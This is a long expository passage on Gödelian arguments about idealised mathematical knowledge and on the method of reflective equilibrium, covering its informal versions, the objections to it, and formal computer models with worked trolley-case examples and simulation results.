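Reinhardt's proofs about knowledge depend on a prior choice of which principles knowledge obeys. Koellner observes that there is little agreement about which principles hold for the idealised mathematician, because people disagree about how ideal she is supposed to be. He is sceptical of the terms of the debate, but grants Lucas and Penrose strong assumptions about her powers to make his criticism as fair as possible. If their conclusion does not follow from these assumptions, it will not follow from weaker ones.

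Reinhardt's impossibility theorem does not have this advantage, because anyone who rejects one of its assumptions can reject the conclusion. Alexander's version at least assumes much less than Koellner's axioms do, because it requires basic logic and arithmetic but not knowledge of every first-order logical truth.

Schwarz raises a more basic worry in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, based on an older puzzle called the Knower paradox. Suppose our language can express "I know the sentence with code number n". Gödel's method then gives a sentence H that is equivalent to "I do not know H". If I know H, then H is true, so I do not know it. Therefore I do not know H, which means H is true. But I seem to have just proved H from premises I know, in which case I do know it.

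The paradox does not assume that a program could list what I know. Schwarz concludes that our concept of mathematical knowledge is subtly inconsistent and that we should not base serious philosophical arguments on it.

Reinhardt's and Alexander's systems avoid the Knower paradox by treating K as an operator, a symbol like "not" that attaches to a sentence, rather than as a property of code numbers. A machine that knows its own program can recover that property, because it knows that "I know φ" is equivalent to "program 57 prints the sentence with φ's code number", so Reinhardt's contradiction is closely related to the paradox. Schwarz's worry gives us reason to doubt that K captures everything people mean by "know", but it does not undermine the theorems, because the constructions by Carlson and Alexander show that their rules for K are consistent.

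Schwarz also looked for a paradox about beliefs, which can be false. Suppose a program could list someone's mathematical beliefs, and these are consistent with Peano arithmetic. By Gödel's second theorem, the beliefs and Peano arithmetic together do not imply the arithmetical sentence that states their consistency. Schwarz first took this to show that nobody can consistently believe that her own mathematical beliefs are consistent.

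A reader pointed out a gap, which Schwarz acknowledged in April 2026. Someone whose only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0 can believe that her mathematical beliefs are consistent without having any belief about the long arithmetical sentence that expresses this. The reader added that a person with finitely many beliefs might be unable to believe that sentence because of its length. If the sentence spells out the code number of each of her beliefs, its own code number will normally be larger than all of them, so the sentence cannot be one of her beliefs.

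### Good evidence instead of proof

A reasoner may not need a proof that its axioms are correct. The logician Georg Kreisel suggested in 1972 that there might be other ways to establish that a formal system is sound. One is experience with similar systems, though he thought we have too little of it to know which statistical principles to apply. He thought our confidence in a system such as *Principia Mathematica* comes instead from reflecting on what its terms are supposed to mean.

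Putnam (1985), in *Reflexive reflections*, tried to show that weaker standards would not help. His argument concerns justified belief in general, including belief based on induction. In *Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments*, Buechner (2020) sets it out in detail. Suppose a procedure P correctly and completely describes which sentences people are justified in accepting on any given evidence. Gödel's method gives a sentence C that is equivalent to "P does not accept C on any evidence". The argument is then:

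1. If P accepts C on some evidence, C is false, so P would license people to accept a mathematical falsehood.
2. So a person is justified in accepting P as a description of justified belief only if she is justified in believing that P never accepts C.
3. Suppose she is justified in accepting P as correct and complete. Then she is justified in believing that P never accepts C.
4. But this is equivalent to C, so she is justified in believing C.
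5. Since P accepts everything that people are justified in believing, it accepts C after all, contrary to what she was justified in believing in step 3.

Putnam concludes that if our minds worked exactly as P describes, we could never be justified in believing that they did. He adds that the argument also applies to procedures that assign degrees of confirmation, where "accepts" means giving a sentence a degree above 0.5.

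The argument seems to require translating "justified" into arithmetic, which Buechner doubts is possible. But C is about which sentences P accepts, and arithmetic can describe those if P is a program. The move from step 1 to step 2 is more doubtful, because justified beliefs are sometimes false. A mathematician who has checked a conjecture for the first billion numbers may be justified in believing it even if it fails for a later one. Putnam could answer that C is unusual, because anyone who notices that P accepts it can work out that it is false. This makes step 2 plausible for someone who reflects on what P implies, but less so for justified belief in general.

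Buechner also objects to a stronger version of Putnam's claim, that no method of inquiry can establish its own consistency to any degree. This would also apply to the reasoning behind the claim, so we would have no reason to trust that reasoning. Hensel and Miłkowski (2014) summarise the objection in *Jeff Buechner, Gödel, Putnam, and Functionalism* by saying that Putnam's proof succeeds if and only if it fails.

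The objection depends on the assumption that we cannot be justified in using a method unless we can prove it consistent. This seems too demanding, since people were justified in doing arithmetic long before anyone asked for a proof of its consistency. If so, a person can also have good reasons to trust axioms that she cannot prove consistent. Her reasons might include what the axioms mean and how well their consequences agree with judgements she already trusts.

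## Reflective equilibrium as an informal method

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed that rules of inference and the particular inferences people accept are justified by their agreement with each other. People amend a rule that leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they reject an inference that breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman wrote that the resulting agreement is "the only justification needed for either". He admitted that this looks circular but called the circle a virtuous one, because both the rules and the accepted inferences can change.

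Goodman compared this with defining the word "tree". A definition has to cover the things people already call trees, but once they have a good one, they can use it to decide whether a tall bamboo is a tree.

John Rawls worked out much the same idea for ethics in his 1950 dissertation and a 1951 paper, and named it "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Philosophers often credit Goodman with inventing the method. Schmidt (2024), in *Defining the method of reflective equilibrium*, thinks it more likely that several people arrived at it independently, and notes that Rawls found it in Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

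### The steps

The method starts from judgements, which may be about particular cases or general. Rawls admitted only "considered" judgements. The person making them should be well informed and calm, should have nothing to gain or lose from the answer, and should feel confident of it. She then goes through these steps:

1. Select her considered judgements on the topic.
2. Propose principles that would account for them.
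3. Look for conflicts between the principles and the judgements.
4. Revise a principle or a judgement to remove each conflict.
5. Repeat until the two sides agree.

### An example from logic

Dicher (2020), in *Reflective Equilibrium on the Fringe*, discusses the argument "All men are mortal, so Socrates is mortal". Suppose someone accepts this argument and proposes the principle that an argument is valid only if no argument of the same form leads from a true premise to a false conclusion. "All whales are mammals, so this shark is a mammal" has the same form, but its premise is true and its conclusion is false. The principle therefore conflicts with their acceptance of the Socrates argument.

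She could reject the argument or weaken the principle. Most logicians would instead say that the argument has an unstated premise, "Socrates is a man". With that premise added, the argument satisfies the principle. This repair is sensible, but the method doesn't require it.

Other conflicts are harder to repair. One example is the sentence "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then what it states is the case, so it isn't true. We can therefore conclude that it isn't true. But that is what it states, so it is true. In classical logic, every other sentence follows from this contradiction.

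The argument uses two rules about truth, which let us go from "snow is white" to "'snow is white' is true" and back. It also chains inferences, so that whatever follows from a conclusion follows from the original premises. Nearly everyone accepts these principles before studying logic. Some logicians restrict the rules about truth, while others keep those rules and give up unrestricted chaining. Dicher argues that we cannot use the method to decide which principle to give up, because each agrees with so many inferences we accept.

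### An example from ethics

Suppose a woman judges it right to divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. She also judges it wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, even though this would save the five. She proposes the principle "do whatever saves the most lives". It fits her first judgement but not her second.

She could keep the principle and accept that pushing the man is right. Or she could amend it to "save the most lives, but never by using someone's body as a tool". To test the amendment, she imagines pulling a lever that drops the man through a trapdoor onto the track. If this seems just as wrong as pushing him, the amended principle fits her judgment. If it seems permissible, she may have been objecting only to the physical contact.

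The philosopher Peter Singer gives a reason to keep the original principle. Brain scans show more activity in areas associated with emotion when people consider cases like the footbridge. Singer suggests that this emotional reaction evolved in response to violence at close quarters and has no moral significance. The woman might agree, or she might reply that an emotion can be appropriate even if it evolved. The method requires her to consider Singer's argument, but it gives her no rule for deciding whether to accept it.

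Both examples leave choices open at every step:

| Step | What the method requires | What the person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Select judgements | Leave out hasty, fearful or self-interested ones | Which ones those are |
| Propose principles | Account for the judgements | Which principles to try |
| Look for conflicts | Work out what the principles imply | How to describe each case and which inferences to trust |
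| Revise | Remove the conflict | Which side to change, and how |
| Stop | Reach agreement | Whether she has considered enough alternatives |

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In a narrow equilibrium, a person fits principles to the judgements she started with and only smooths out irregularities. Rawls and the philosopher Norman Daniels preferred a wide equilibrium, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from other subjects. Singer's argument belongs to a wide equilibrium because it draws on psychology and evolution.

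People can revise even a moral principle when the facts change. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025), the introduction to a collection of papers in *Synthese*, describes an example by Manuel Cordes. British law prohibited trying a person twice for the same crime. After DNA testing became available, this principle conflicted with people's judgments about particular cases, and lawmakers relaxed it.

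Background theories add support only if there is some separate reason to believe them. Daniels therefore proposed an independence constraint, under which the support for a background theory must not come only from the judgements that the principle was designed to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of what can go wrong. Suppose a man is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and so adopts the principle that everyone should have enough. He then offers two further statements in its support:

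- Nobody should be badly off except through their own free choice.
- Nobody ever makes a free choice.

Together, these two statements imply that nobody should be badly off at all. They would give his principle new support if his reason for denying free choice came from physics, but not if his only reason were his original conviction that nobody should be very badly off.

Michael DePaul thinks the constraint is unnecessary, because someone who invents background beliefs to suit his moral judgements is not following the method. But people can do this without noticing, so the constraint seems useful as a check. Schmidt treats it as an optional addition that a user of the method would have to justify.

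### Can a fallacy be in equilibrium?

After a fair coin lands heads five times in a row, many people feel that tails is more likely on the next toss, which is the gambler's fallacy. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued in 1980 that some people would also accept a matching general principle, such as "the longer an outcome has failed to occur, the more likely it becomes". These people's principle and judgements would agree, so on Goodman's account they would be justified in reasoning this way. Stich and Nisbett concluded that such agreement is not enough for justification.

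L. Jonathan Cohen took nearly the opposite view in 1981. He held that ordinary people's intuitions are the basis of any standard of rationality, much as speakers' judgements about sentences are the basis of a grammar. So an experiment can reveal slips in people's reasoning, but it can't show that their underlying competence is irrational. If the gambler's fallacy survived reflection, Cohen would have to accept it as part of the standard or find an independent reason to call it a slip.

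The usual reply to Stich and Nisbett is that a wide equilibrium would include probability theory. Anyone who accepts that all 64 possible sequences of six coin tosses are equally likely must also accept that five heads are as likely to be followed by a head as by a tail, and so has to give up the gambler's principle. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, add that many people have corrected themselves in this way.

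Stich later objected that even a wide equilibrium can leave someone with an absurd rule. Beisbart and Brun think this objection demands too much. They hold that a person can be justified, given what she knows, in believing something false, and that people with different evidence can be justified in believing different things. They also point out that Stich and Nisbett rely on their own intuition when they call the gambler's rule obviously invalid.

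These replies defend the method as an account of what a particular person is entitled to believe. They are less helpful for finding normative axioms. A gambler who has never encountered probability theory might be justified in using his rule, even though people in general ought not to reason by it.

### Poor starting judgements

Wider reading may not rescue someone whose starting judgements are bad enough. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine a person who judges, with full confidence and in calm circumstances, that killing at random is morally required. Her judgement would count as considered by Rawls's tests, because they do not restrict its content. The philosopher Richard Brandt made a similar complaint in 1979, arguing that believing a statement does not make it credible, so someone could end up with a coherent fiction.

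Excluding unreasonable judgements at the start raises the problem of the criterion again, so defenders of the method prefer to let them in and remove them later, using theories about when memory, perception or moral intuition is reliable. If no revision brings everything into agreement, the person never reaches equilibrium, and her bad judgements gain no justification.

Beisbart and Brun concede that agreement among commitments cannot produce justification on its own. At least some of the commitments in the final state must be credible for reasons other than their fit with the rest, and agreement can then make them more credible.

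Witnesses in court show how this could work. Suppose a car was either red or blue, with equal probability, and three witnesses who have not spoken to each other all report that it was red. If each is right 60% of the time, the probability that the car was red is

0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.216 / 0.280, or about 77%.

If each witness is right only 50% of the time, the same calculation gives 50%, so their agreement adds no evidence. It also adds none if two of them just repeated what the third told them.

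A person's moral judgements may be more like those last witnesses, since many of the judgements come from the same upbringing. Beisbart and Brun assume that agreement can raise modest credibility to the level justification requires, and leave it to formal work to show how. They do not claim to know how much independent credibility the method needs.

### How much may change?

Brandt also complained in 1985 that the method "seems to amount to no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". This fairly describes narrow equilibrium, but wide equilibrium allows a person to revise any judgement, however firmly she held it. DePaul argues that she may undergo something like a conversion, for example after reading Marx or Nietzsche, and reject most of what she started with.

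Unlimited revision would make the method trivial, however, because someone could pick any theory and change all her judgements to fit it. Beisbart and Brun therefore require her to respect her starting commitments at least enough to stay on the same subject. For example, a theory on which promises have no force would hardly be a theory of promises.

Agreement would also be trivial if she declared her list of judgements to be her principles, and the result would explain no more than Craig's repetitive axioms. To prevent this, Beisbart and Brun require the principles to serve goals such as simplicity and wide scope. These goals give her a reason to revise judgements that were already consistent with each other. But the goals can conflict, since a simpler principle may fit fewer cases, so she has to decide how much each goal matters.

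### Reaching different equilibria

Kelly and McGrath distinguish two ways the method might fail to give a single answer. Different people might reach different equilibria, or one person might be able to reach several.

The second can happen even if she follows a fixed rule for resolving conflicts. Suppose a man holds three judgements, from least to most confident:

- (A) It is fine to cancel a dull lunch appointment.
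- (B) People must always keep their promises.
- (C) It is right to break a promise to save a drowning child.

He regards an appointment as a promise, so B conflicts with both A and C. Whenever two judgements conflict, he drops the one he is less sure of. If he compares A with B first, he drops A, then drops B when he compares it with C, and is left with only C. If he starts with B and C, he drops B, so A no longer conflicts with anything and he keeps both A and C.

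He might notice this and restore A, but people with hundreds of judgements can't try every order. Order also influences the judgements themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which professional philosophers' judgements about moral cases depended on the order in which they read the cases, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

T. M. Scanlon, one of the method's best-known defenders, recommends that two people who reach different equilibria look for the point where they diverged and ask whether either would now decide differently. If both remain satisfied, he accepts that two conflicting views may be equally justified. Folke Tersman suggests acting earlier, by having both people leave out any judgement that someone equally competent rejects, because it should not count as a considered judgement. This should bring their views closer together, but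 Tersman admits that it leaves fewer judgements for choosing between principles, so ties are more likely. Researchers have begun to use computer simulations to test how often such differences arise.

Beisbart and Brun consider it a mistake to expect a unique result, since any theory of justification has to allow for limited reasoners and for ties between theories. This is reasonable for a theory of justification, but it means that anyone using the method to derive the axioms of human reasoning may end up with several sets of axioms and no way to choose between them.

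### Testing logic with logic

Applying the method to logic raises a further difficulty, because a person needs logic to find out whether her judgements and principles agree. Suppose she believes the following:

- If Ann has an essay to write, she will study late.
- Ann has an essay to write.
- Ann will not study late.

By modus ponens, the first two statements imply that Ann will study late, which contradicts the third. So she has to revise something. But if modus ponens is the rule she is testing, she could reject it and conclude that there was never a conflict, so whether the test detects a problem depends on the rule being tested.

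One response is to hold part of logic fixed. Stewart Shapiro argues that the method can justify rival logics only if we accept that logic has a "core". A core would give everyone a shared test of agreement, but if nobody could revise it, it would be an exception to Goodman's claim that rules and particular inferences can both be revised. In a separate paper, Brun defends reasonable disagreement between rival logics against Shapiro's argument. He holds that people can use the method to develop and justify rival logics before they have a full system, but that someone working within a full system can no longer be a pluralist of this kind.

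A more modest option is to keep some rules fixed while testing others, and later change which rules are fixed. This would work for most of logic, but probably not for universal instantiation or modus ponens, if Suki Finn is right that nobody can adopt those rules without already having them.

### The dispute over logic

Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda are among the method's main defenders in logic. In their view, logicians extract the forms of arguments from ordinary language and then adjust the resulting rules and people's verdicts to fit each other. Dicher agrees that this account describes simple cases such as the argument about Socrates quite well, but he thinks the method gives no real guidance in harder ones.

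Woods, in *Against Reflective Equilibrium for Logical Theorizing*, distinguishes between comparing complete logics and repairing one logic a piece at a time. Comparing complete logics can send us back and forth between two of them, because whichever one we use to judge, the other may come out better. Piecemeal repair, which Goodman recommended, might avoid this, but Woods objects that it leaves too many degrees of freedom. When a rule and an inference conflict, we can revise either of them, the background theory, or even the belief that made them seem to conflict.

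Dicher tried holding the background theory fixed and found a different problem: the theory then overrides ordinary practice. For example, a mathematician may regard this inference as logically valid: 0 has a certain property, 1 has it, 2 has it, and so on forever, so every whole number has it. She may later decide that no rule of logic can have infinitely many premises, and stop counting the inference as logically valid. Her general views about logic settle the matter, although the inference itself seems as good as ever.

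He also argues that the method favours weak logics. In a logic called FDE, a statement can be both true and false, and a contradiction does not imply everything. The philosopher Jc Beall has used it to make sense of the Christian doctrine that Christ is both unchangeable, being divine, and changeable, being human. FDE lacks many inferences that people ordinarily accept, but its defender can reply that those inferences are valid only in particular subjects and are not part of logic. A weak logic is easy to reconcile with other beliefs because it rules out so little, and the view that no argument is logically valid would be the easiest to reconcile.

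This objection is weaker if principles must also serve goals such as wide scope, as Beisbart and Brun require, because a logic that explains hardly any valid inferences would serve that goal poorly. But the theorist would still have to decide how much weight to give scope.

Martin (2024), in *Reflective equilibrium in logic*, is less hostile to the method and asks what a workable version would look like. He argues that it should start from whether people find an inference acceptable, because "valid" is a technical term that most people have never learned. He says it should also draw on background theories, treat a logic as more than a list of rules, and describe how a community of logicians reaches agreement.

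However, Martin thinks another account already does all this. In his "predictivism", logicians use a theory to predict which inferences people will find acceptable, and judge it by its predictions and by how much it explains. Brun and colleagues summarise three differences from reflective equilibrium. Some judgements, such as those about certain steps in mathematical proofs, are not open to revision. A good theory has to explain the judgements as well as agree with them. And a logician can reasonably keep a good theory that conflicts with a few judgements, without revising either. The last point seems true of science, where researchers often tolerate anomalies. But predictivism still has the problem of testing logic with logic, because deriving a prediction also requires inference, as Martin acknowledges.

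### Is it a method at all?

Richard Foley complained in 1993 that the method amounts to taking all the relevant data into account and resolving conflicts in whatever way seems best. Singer called wide equilibrium close to vacuous, because its defenders respond to each criticism by adding it to the considerations to be weighed.

Scanlon accepts much of this but denies that the method is empty. The method rules out declaring one class of judgements justified in advance or leaving another class out. Descartes, for example, could not follow it if he insisted on building everything on truths he would never revise.

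Schmidt goes further and defines the method by four rules:

1. Start from your own beliefs, along with any hypotheses you consider worth examining.
2. Treat every belief as open to revision.
3. Consider everything relevant, as far as time allows, and compare whole systems of belief.
4. Choose the system that you find most plausible overall.

These rules are clear enough to show when someone is not following the method. But Schmidt leaves "plausible" undefined, so the fourth rule still relies on the judgement Foley complained about, and two people could follow all four rules and choose different systems.

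### What kind of justification?

On Schmidt's account, the justification for a belief in reflective equilibrium is internal, meaning that the person has good reason to hold the belief given everything else she believes. She can offer the same reasons to other people, but those who start from different beliefs may find them unconvincing. Schmidt does not claim that such a belief is likely to be true, or that it amounts to knowledge if it is.

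Beisbart and Brun also think the method provides the kind of justification we need to understand a subject through a theory, rather than the kind we need for knowledge. This makes it acceptable to trade some accuracy for simplicity, because a simple moral principle that people can apply may help them understand morality better than a complicated one that is slightly more accurate. Tersman disagrees, and holds that the method justifies moral beliefs relative to the aim of finding the truth.

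Beisbart and Brun set four conditions for full equilibrium. A person's commitments and principles must agree with each other and with her background theories, the principles must serve her goals for a theory, the result must respect her starting commitments, and some commitments must be independently credible. People are unlikely to meet all four conditions completely, so Beisbart and Brun treat equilibrium as an ideal that one can approach.

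Finnur Dellsén's paper in the *Synthese* collection defines equilibrium more exactly. A person is in equilibrium if her degrees of belief obey the probability axioms and everything she accepts follows from the comprehensive theory that those degrees of belief support best. Because the definition includes the probability axioms, it could not justify them to someone who doubted them.

Dellsén defines the final state but does not describe how to reach it. Beisbart and Brun are surprised by how little anyone has said about the details of that process, and they ask whether its rules for adjusting beliefs could be written down exactly.

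## Reflective equilibrium as a computer model

A computer could carry out reflective equilibrium if someone specified exactly what counts as an improvement and which changes to try. Beisbart, Betz and Brun did this for a simplified version in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). A working program shows that at least the central idea can be stated consistently.

### Sentences, commitments and theories

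The model begins with a pool of sentences about one topic, together with their negations. The user fixes this pool in advance, along with the logical relations between the sentences. The paper's main example has seven sentences with no particular content, but it is easier to follow if they are about trolley cases:

- (s₁) Using someone's body as a tool is always wrong, but diverting a danger from more people to fewer is right.
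- (s₂) Doing whatever saves the most lives is always right.
- (s₃) It is wrong to kill one person for an organ that would save one other.
- (s₄) It is wrong to drop a man through a trapdoor to stop a trolley that would kill five.
- (s₅) It is right to divert the trolley from five people to one.
- (s₆) It is right to push the man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.
- (s₇) It is right to send the only lifeboat to five people rather than one.

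In the paper, s₁ implies s₃, s₄, s₅ and the negation of s₆, while s₂ implies s₅, s₆, s₇ and the negation of s₄. So s₁ and s₂ cannot both be true.

A person's commitments are the sentences and negations she accepts. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may contain less obvious contradictions, such as the one between s₂ and s₄. She may also have no view on a sentence. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the pool that serve as her principles, and its content is everything that follows from them. For example, the content of the theory s₁ is s₁, s₃, s₄, s₅ and the negations of s₂ and s₆.

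### Three measures and a total score

The program scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures. Account measures how well the theory's content matches the commitments. Systematicity is higher for theories with few principles and a lot of content. Faithfulness measures how many of the starting commitments the person has kept.

For account and faithfulness, the program compares two sets of views, one sentence at a time, and adds up penalties:

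| Measure | Sets compared | They contradict each other | Only the first has a view | Only the second has a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Commitments, theory's content | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Faithfulness | Starting commitments, current commitments | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Let a and f be the total penalties for account and faithfulness, N the number of sentences (not counting negations), p the number of principles and q the number of sentences in the theory's content. The appendix of *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* defines the measures as follows:

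A = 1 − (a/N)²

S = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)²

F = 1 − (f/N)²

A theory with no principles has a systematicity of 0. Because of the squares, a first mismatch lowers account less than later ones do. With seven sentences, the first full mismatch lowers account by 1/49 and the second by another 3/49.

The total score, which the paper calls achievement, is a weighted sum:

Z = α_A A + α_S S + α_F F.

The weights are at least 0 and add up to 1. In the worked cases they are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

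### Revising theory and commitments in turn

The person starts with her commitments and an arbitrary theory, and then follows these steps:

1. Keep the commitments fixed and choose the theory that gives the highest total score.
2. Keep the theory fixed and choose the commitments that give the highest total score.
3. Repeat until neither step changes anything.

When several options tie for the best score, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random.

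This process always stops, because she changes something only when the change raises her score, so she can never return to an earlier combination, and the number of combinations is finite. With seven sentences there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sets of commitments, because she can accept each sentence, reject it or have no view.

She may still miss the best combination, which the paper calls a global optimum, because reaching it might require changing her theory and commitments at the same time. A full equilibrium is a global optimum in which the theory's content is exactly the same as the commitments.

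### Repairing an inconsistent starting point

In the paper's case B, a woman starts with s₂, s₃, s₄ and s₅. She believes that it is always right to do whatever saves the most lives, but also that it is wrong to drop the man through the trapdoor, so her commitments are inconsistent.

She first compares every possible theory. Four of them score as follows, with faithfulness at 1 because she has not changed any commitments yet:

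| Theory | Account penalty | Account | Systematicity | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1.6 | 0.948 | 1 | 0.982 |
| s₂, s₃ | 1.9 | 0.926 | 0.980 | 0.963 |
| s₂ | 2.9 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.940 |
| s₃, s₄, s₅ | 1.0 | 0.980 | 0.750 | 0.855 |

The theory s₁ contradicts her commitment to s₂, which adds a penalty of 1. It also implies s₁ itself and the negation of s₆, and each adds a penalty of 0.3 because she has no view on s₁ or s₆. Using s₃, s₄ and s₅ as separate principles would fit her commitments better but be much less systematic, so she adopts s₁.

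She then reconsiders her commitments. Keeping s₂ would lower account by 1/49, which at a weight of 0.35 would lower her score by about 0.007. Rejecting it would lower faithfulness by 1/49, but at a weight of 0.10 this would lower her score by only 0.002. So she rejects s₂. She also accepts s₁ and the negation of s₆, because her theory implies them and new commitments carry no penalty. Her score is now 0.998, and no further change would improve it. Her commitments match the content of her theory exactly, so she is in full equilibrium. If she had kept s₂ as her principle and given up s₃ and s₄, she would have scored 0.992.

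An informal user of the method might well make the same repair.

### Two equally good outcomes

Case C starts with s₃, s₄, s₅, s₆ and s₇. These commitments are consistent, although few people would approve of pushing the man and disapprove of the trapdoor. The process runs as follows:

| Step | Theory | Accepts | Rejects | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a theory | s₂, s₃ | s₃, s₄, s₅, s₆, s₇ | none | 0.970 |
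| 2. Revise commitments | s₂, s₃ | s₂, s₃, s₅, s₆, s₇ | s₁, s₄ | 0.987 |
| 3. Revise theory | s₂ | s₂, s₃, s₅, s₆, s₇ | s₁, s₄ | 0.991 |
| 4. Revise commitments | s₂ | s₂, s₅, s₆, s₇ | s₁, s₄ | 0.992 |

In step 1, the theory made up of s₁ and s₇ had exactly the same score as the one the person chose, so she picked between them at random. The other choice would have led her to s₁ as her only principle, again with a score of 0.992. Both end states are full equilibria, but she thinks it right to push the man in only one of them.

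She also gives up s₃ and s₄ because a single principle is simpler, although neither contradicted anything she believed at the start. In step 4, giving up s₃ gains 0.35/49 in account and loses 0.30/49 in faithfulness, so the decision is close. With weights of 0.35, 0.53 and 0.12, she would keep s₃ as a judgement that her theory doesn't explain, so she would not reach a full equilibrium. Beisbart and colleagues found that their results hold for a range of weights, but the weights used here are near the edge of that range.

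### How often the process finds the best state

Beisbart and colleagues also ran the program 500 times on the same seven sentences with random starting commitments. 95% of the runs ended in a global optimum, and 75% of those optima were full equilibria (about 71% of all runs). In another 500 runs, they used the starting commitments from their worked cases and varied the weights at random. Of these runs, 88% ended in a global optimum, and 65% of those optima were full equilibria (about 57% of all runs).

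The process sometimes misses the best state, so it matters whether the process or the state is supposed to justify a belief. A person might be justified because she followed the right rules, wherever they led. Or the rules might only be a means of reaching a high-scoring state, in which case we could replace them with better ones. Beisbart and colleagues mostly take the second view but leave the question open.

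### Do different starting points lead to agreement?

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the model to test the objection that people who follow the method need not agree. He generated 13,000 random sets of logical relations among seven sentences and gave each two random sets of starting commitments, making 26,000 runs. He searched for weights that often produced full equilibria and chose 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

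Even so, only 13,621 starting points, or 52%, led to a full equilibrium. Of these, 77% led to just one and the rest to several, depending on how the program broke ties. In 2,444 pairs, both starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs, or 27%, it was the same one.

People can also agree more without agreeing completely. Freivogel counted two sets of commitments as compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. Among pairs in which both sides reached full equilibrium, 7% were compatible at the start and 31% at the end. Part of this increase occurred because many of the random starting sets were inconsistent, and an inconsistent set can't be compatible with any other. A finer measure of similarity, which compares the two sets sentence by sentence, rose only slightly.

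Freivogel then examined whether the method could justify just any position. For 30 sets of logical relations, he tried all 2,186 non-empty sets of starting commitments. In a typical case, 870 of these led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria, so the method rules out a great deal. However, in all 30 cases, every sentence appeared in some equilibrium and its negation in another. Someone with a sufficiently different starting point could therefore justify the opposite verdict on any single sentence. Freivogel does not think this is a serious problem, because people who discovered such a disagreement would have reason to reflect further. This seems right about real people, but the people in the model never find out what anyone else believes.

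In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Overly Conservative?*, Freivogel (2024) examined Richard Brandt's complaint that the method only reshuffles a person's prejudices. His simulations compared the model with deliberately conservative procedures on measures such as whether inconsistencies survive and how simple the resulting principles are. The model did clearly better for some weights, generally those that favour account and systematicity. Whether Brandt's complaint is fair therefore depends on how much weight the user gives to faithfulness.

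In the largest test, *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared the original model with three variants. One replaced the squares in the formulas, for which they found no stated reason, with simple proportions. Another let a person change her view on only one sentence at a time, as Nelson Goodman's description suggests, and the third made both changes. The 576,000 set-ups combined pools of six to nine sentences, 200 sets of logical relations, 20 starting points for each and 36 combinations of weights. The results depended heavily on the pool size and the weights, so Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about which variant performs best.

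They also note that the model breaks down at extreme weights. If faithfulness has no weight, any single sentence can serve as the whole theory, and the person gets a perfect score by accepting it and whatever follows from it. Even with the original weights, the woman in case B would score 0.982 if she believed only s₅. Any theory with one principle gets the maximum score for systematicity, however little it explains.

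### Considering one case at a time

In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, a person can survey every sentence from the start. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) instead models a person who encounters cases one at a time, as philosophers do when someone thinks of a new counterexample.

The model represents a case as a string such as YYYN, where each letter records whether the case has some feature, for example whether a promise was in writing. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the maximum share of features on which a case can differ from the central case and still be covered. A principle with central case YYYY and a tolerance of 0.25 covers YYYY and the four cases that differ from it in one feature.

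The person has intuitions about whether to accept or reject some cases. If she has no intuition about a case, or her intuition agrees with her principle, she follows the principle. If her intuition conflicts with the principle, she can change the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the decision. She never reopens a case she has already decided, and any change to her principle has to be consistent with her earlier decisions. These rules guarantee that everyone reaches equilibrium.

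They do not guarantee that people reach the same one. Suppose two people start with YYYN as the central case and a tolerance of 0.25, and both feel that they should accept NYYY. It differs from YYYN in two features, so their principle excludes it. One person changes her central case to YYYY and the other changes hers to NYYN. Both new principles cover NYYY. They then consider YYYY, which neither has an intuition about. The first person accepts it and the second rejects it, and neither will revisit the decision.

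Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people. When the members started with different principles, they ended with nearly ten different equilibria on average. Groups that started with the same principle agreed more, but they diverged as the number of intuitions increased, because they had another choice to make at each conflict. People who mostly adjusted their tolerance agreed more often than people who mostly changed their central case. Groups came close to full agreement only when the members also shared a strategy for resolving conflicts, a ranking of the features, the proportion of cases with intuitions and the order of the cases. Clustering the intuitions around a single necessary feature increased agreement only when there were few intuitions.

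These results look worse for the method than Freivogel's, but Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn that the two models differ too much for a direct comparison. Their simulated people have no preference for simple theories, and Freivogel thinks this preference brings views together in his simulations. They also can't revise a verdict once they have given it, whereas Goodman's method allows any judgement to change. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this restriction to guarantee that everyone would reach equilibrium, but it probably makes early differences last longer than they would in real life. They suspect that people who exchanged information would agree much more often.

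### What the user has to supply

In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, every step after the start is formal, apart from random choices between ties. But someone must first supply the pool of sentences, and leaving out one sentence can reverse the result. If s₁ is missing from the pool in case B, the woman can't discover it. With the same weights, she adopts s₂ and s₃ as her theory, gives up s₄, and then drops s₃ as well. She concludes that it is right to push the man off the footbridge, whereas with s₁ she concluded that it was not. The program doesn't invent new principles, which is often the hardest part of the informal method.

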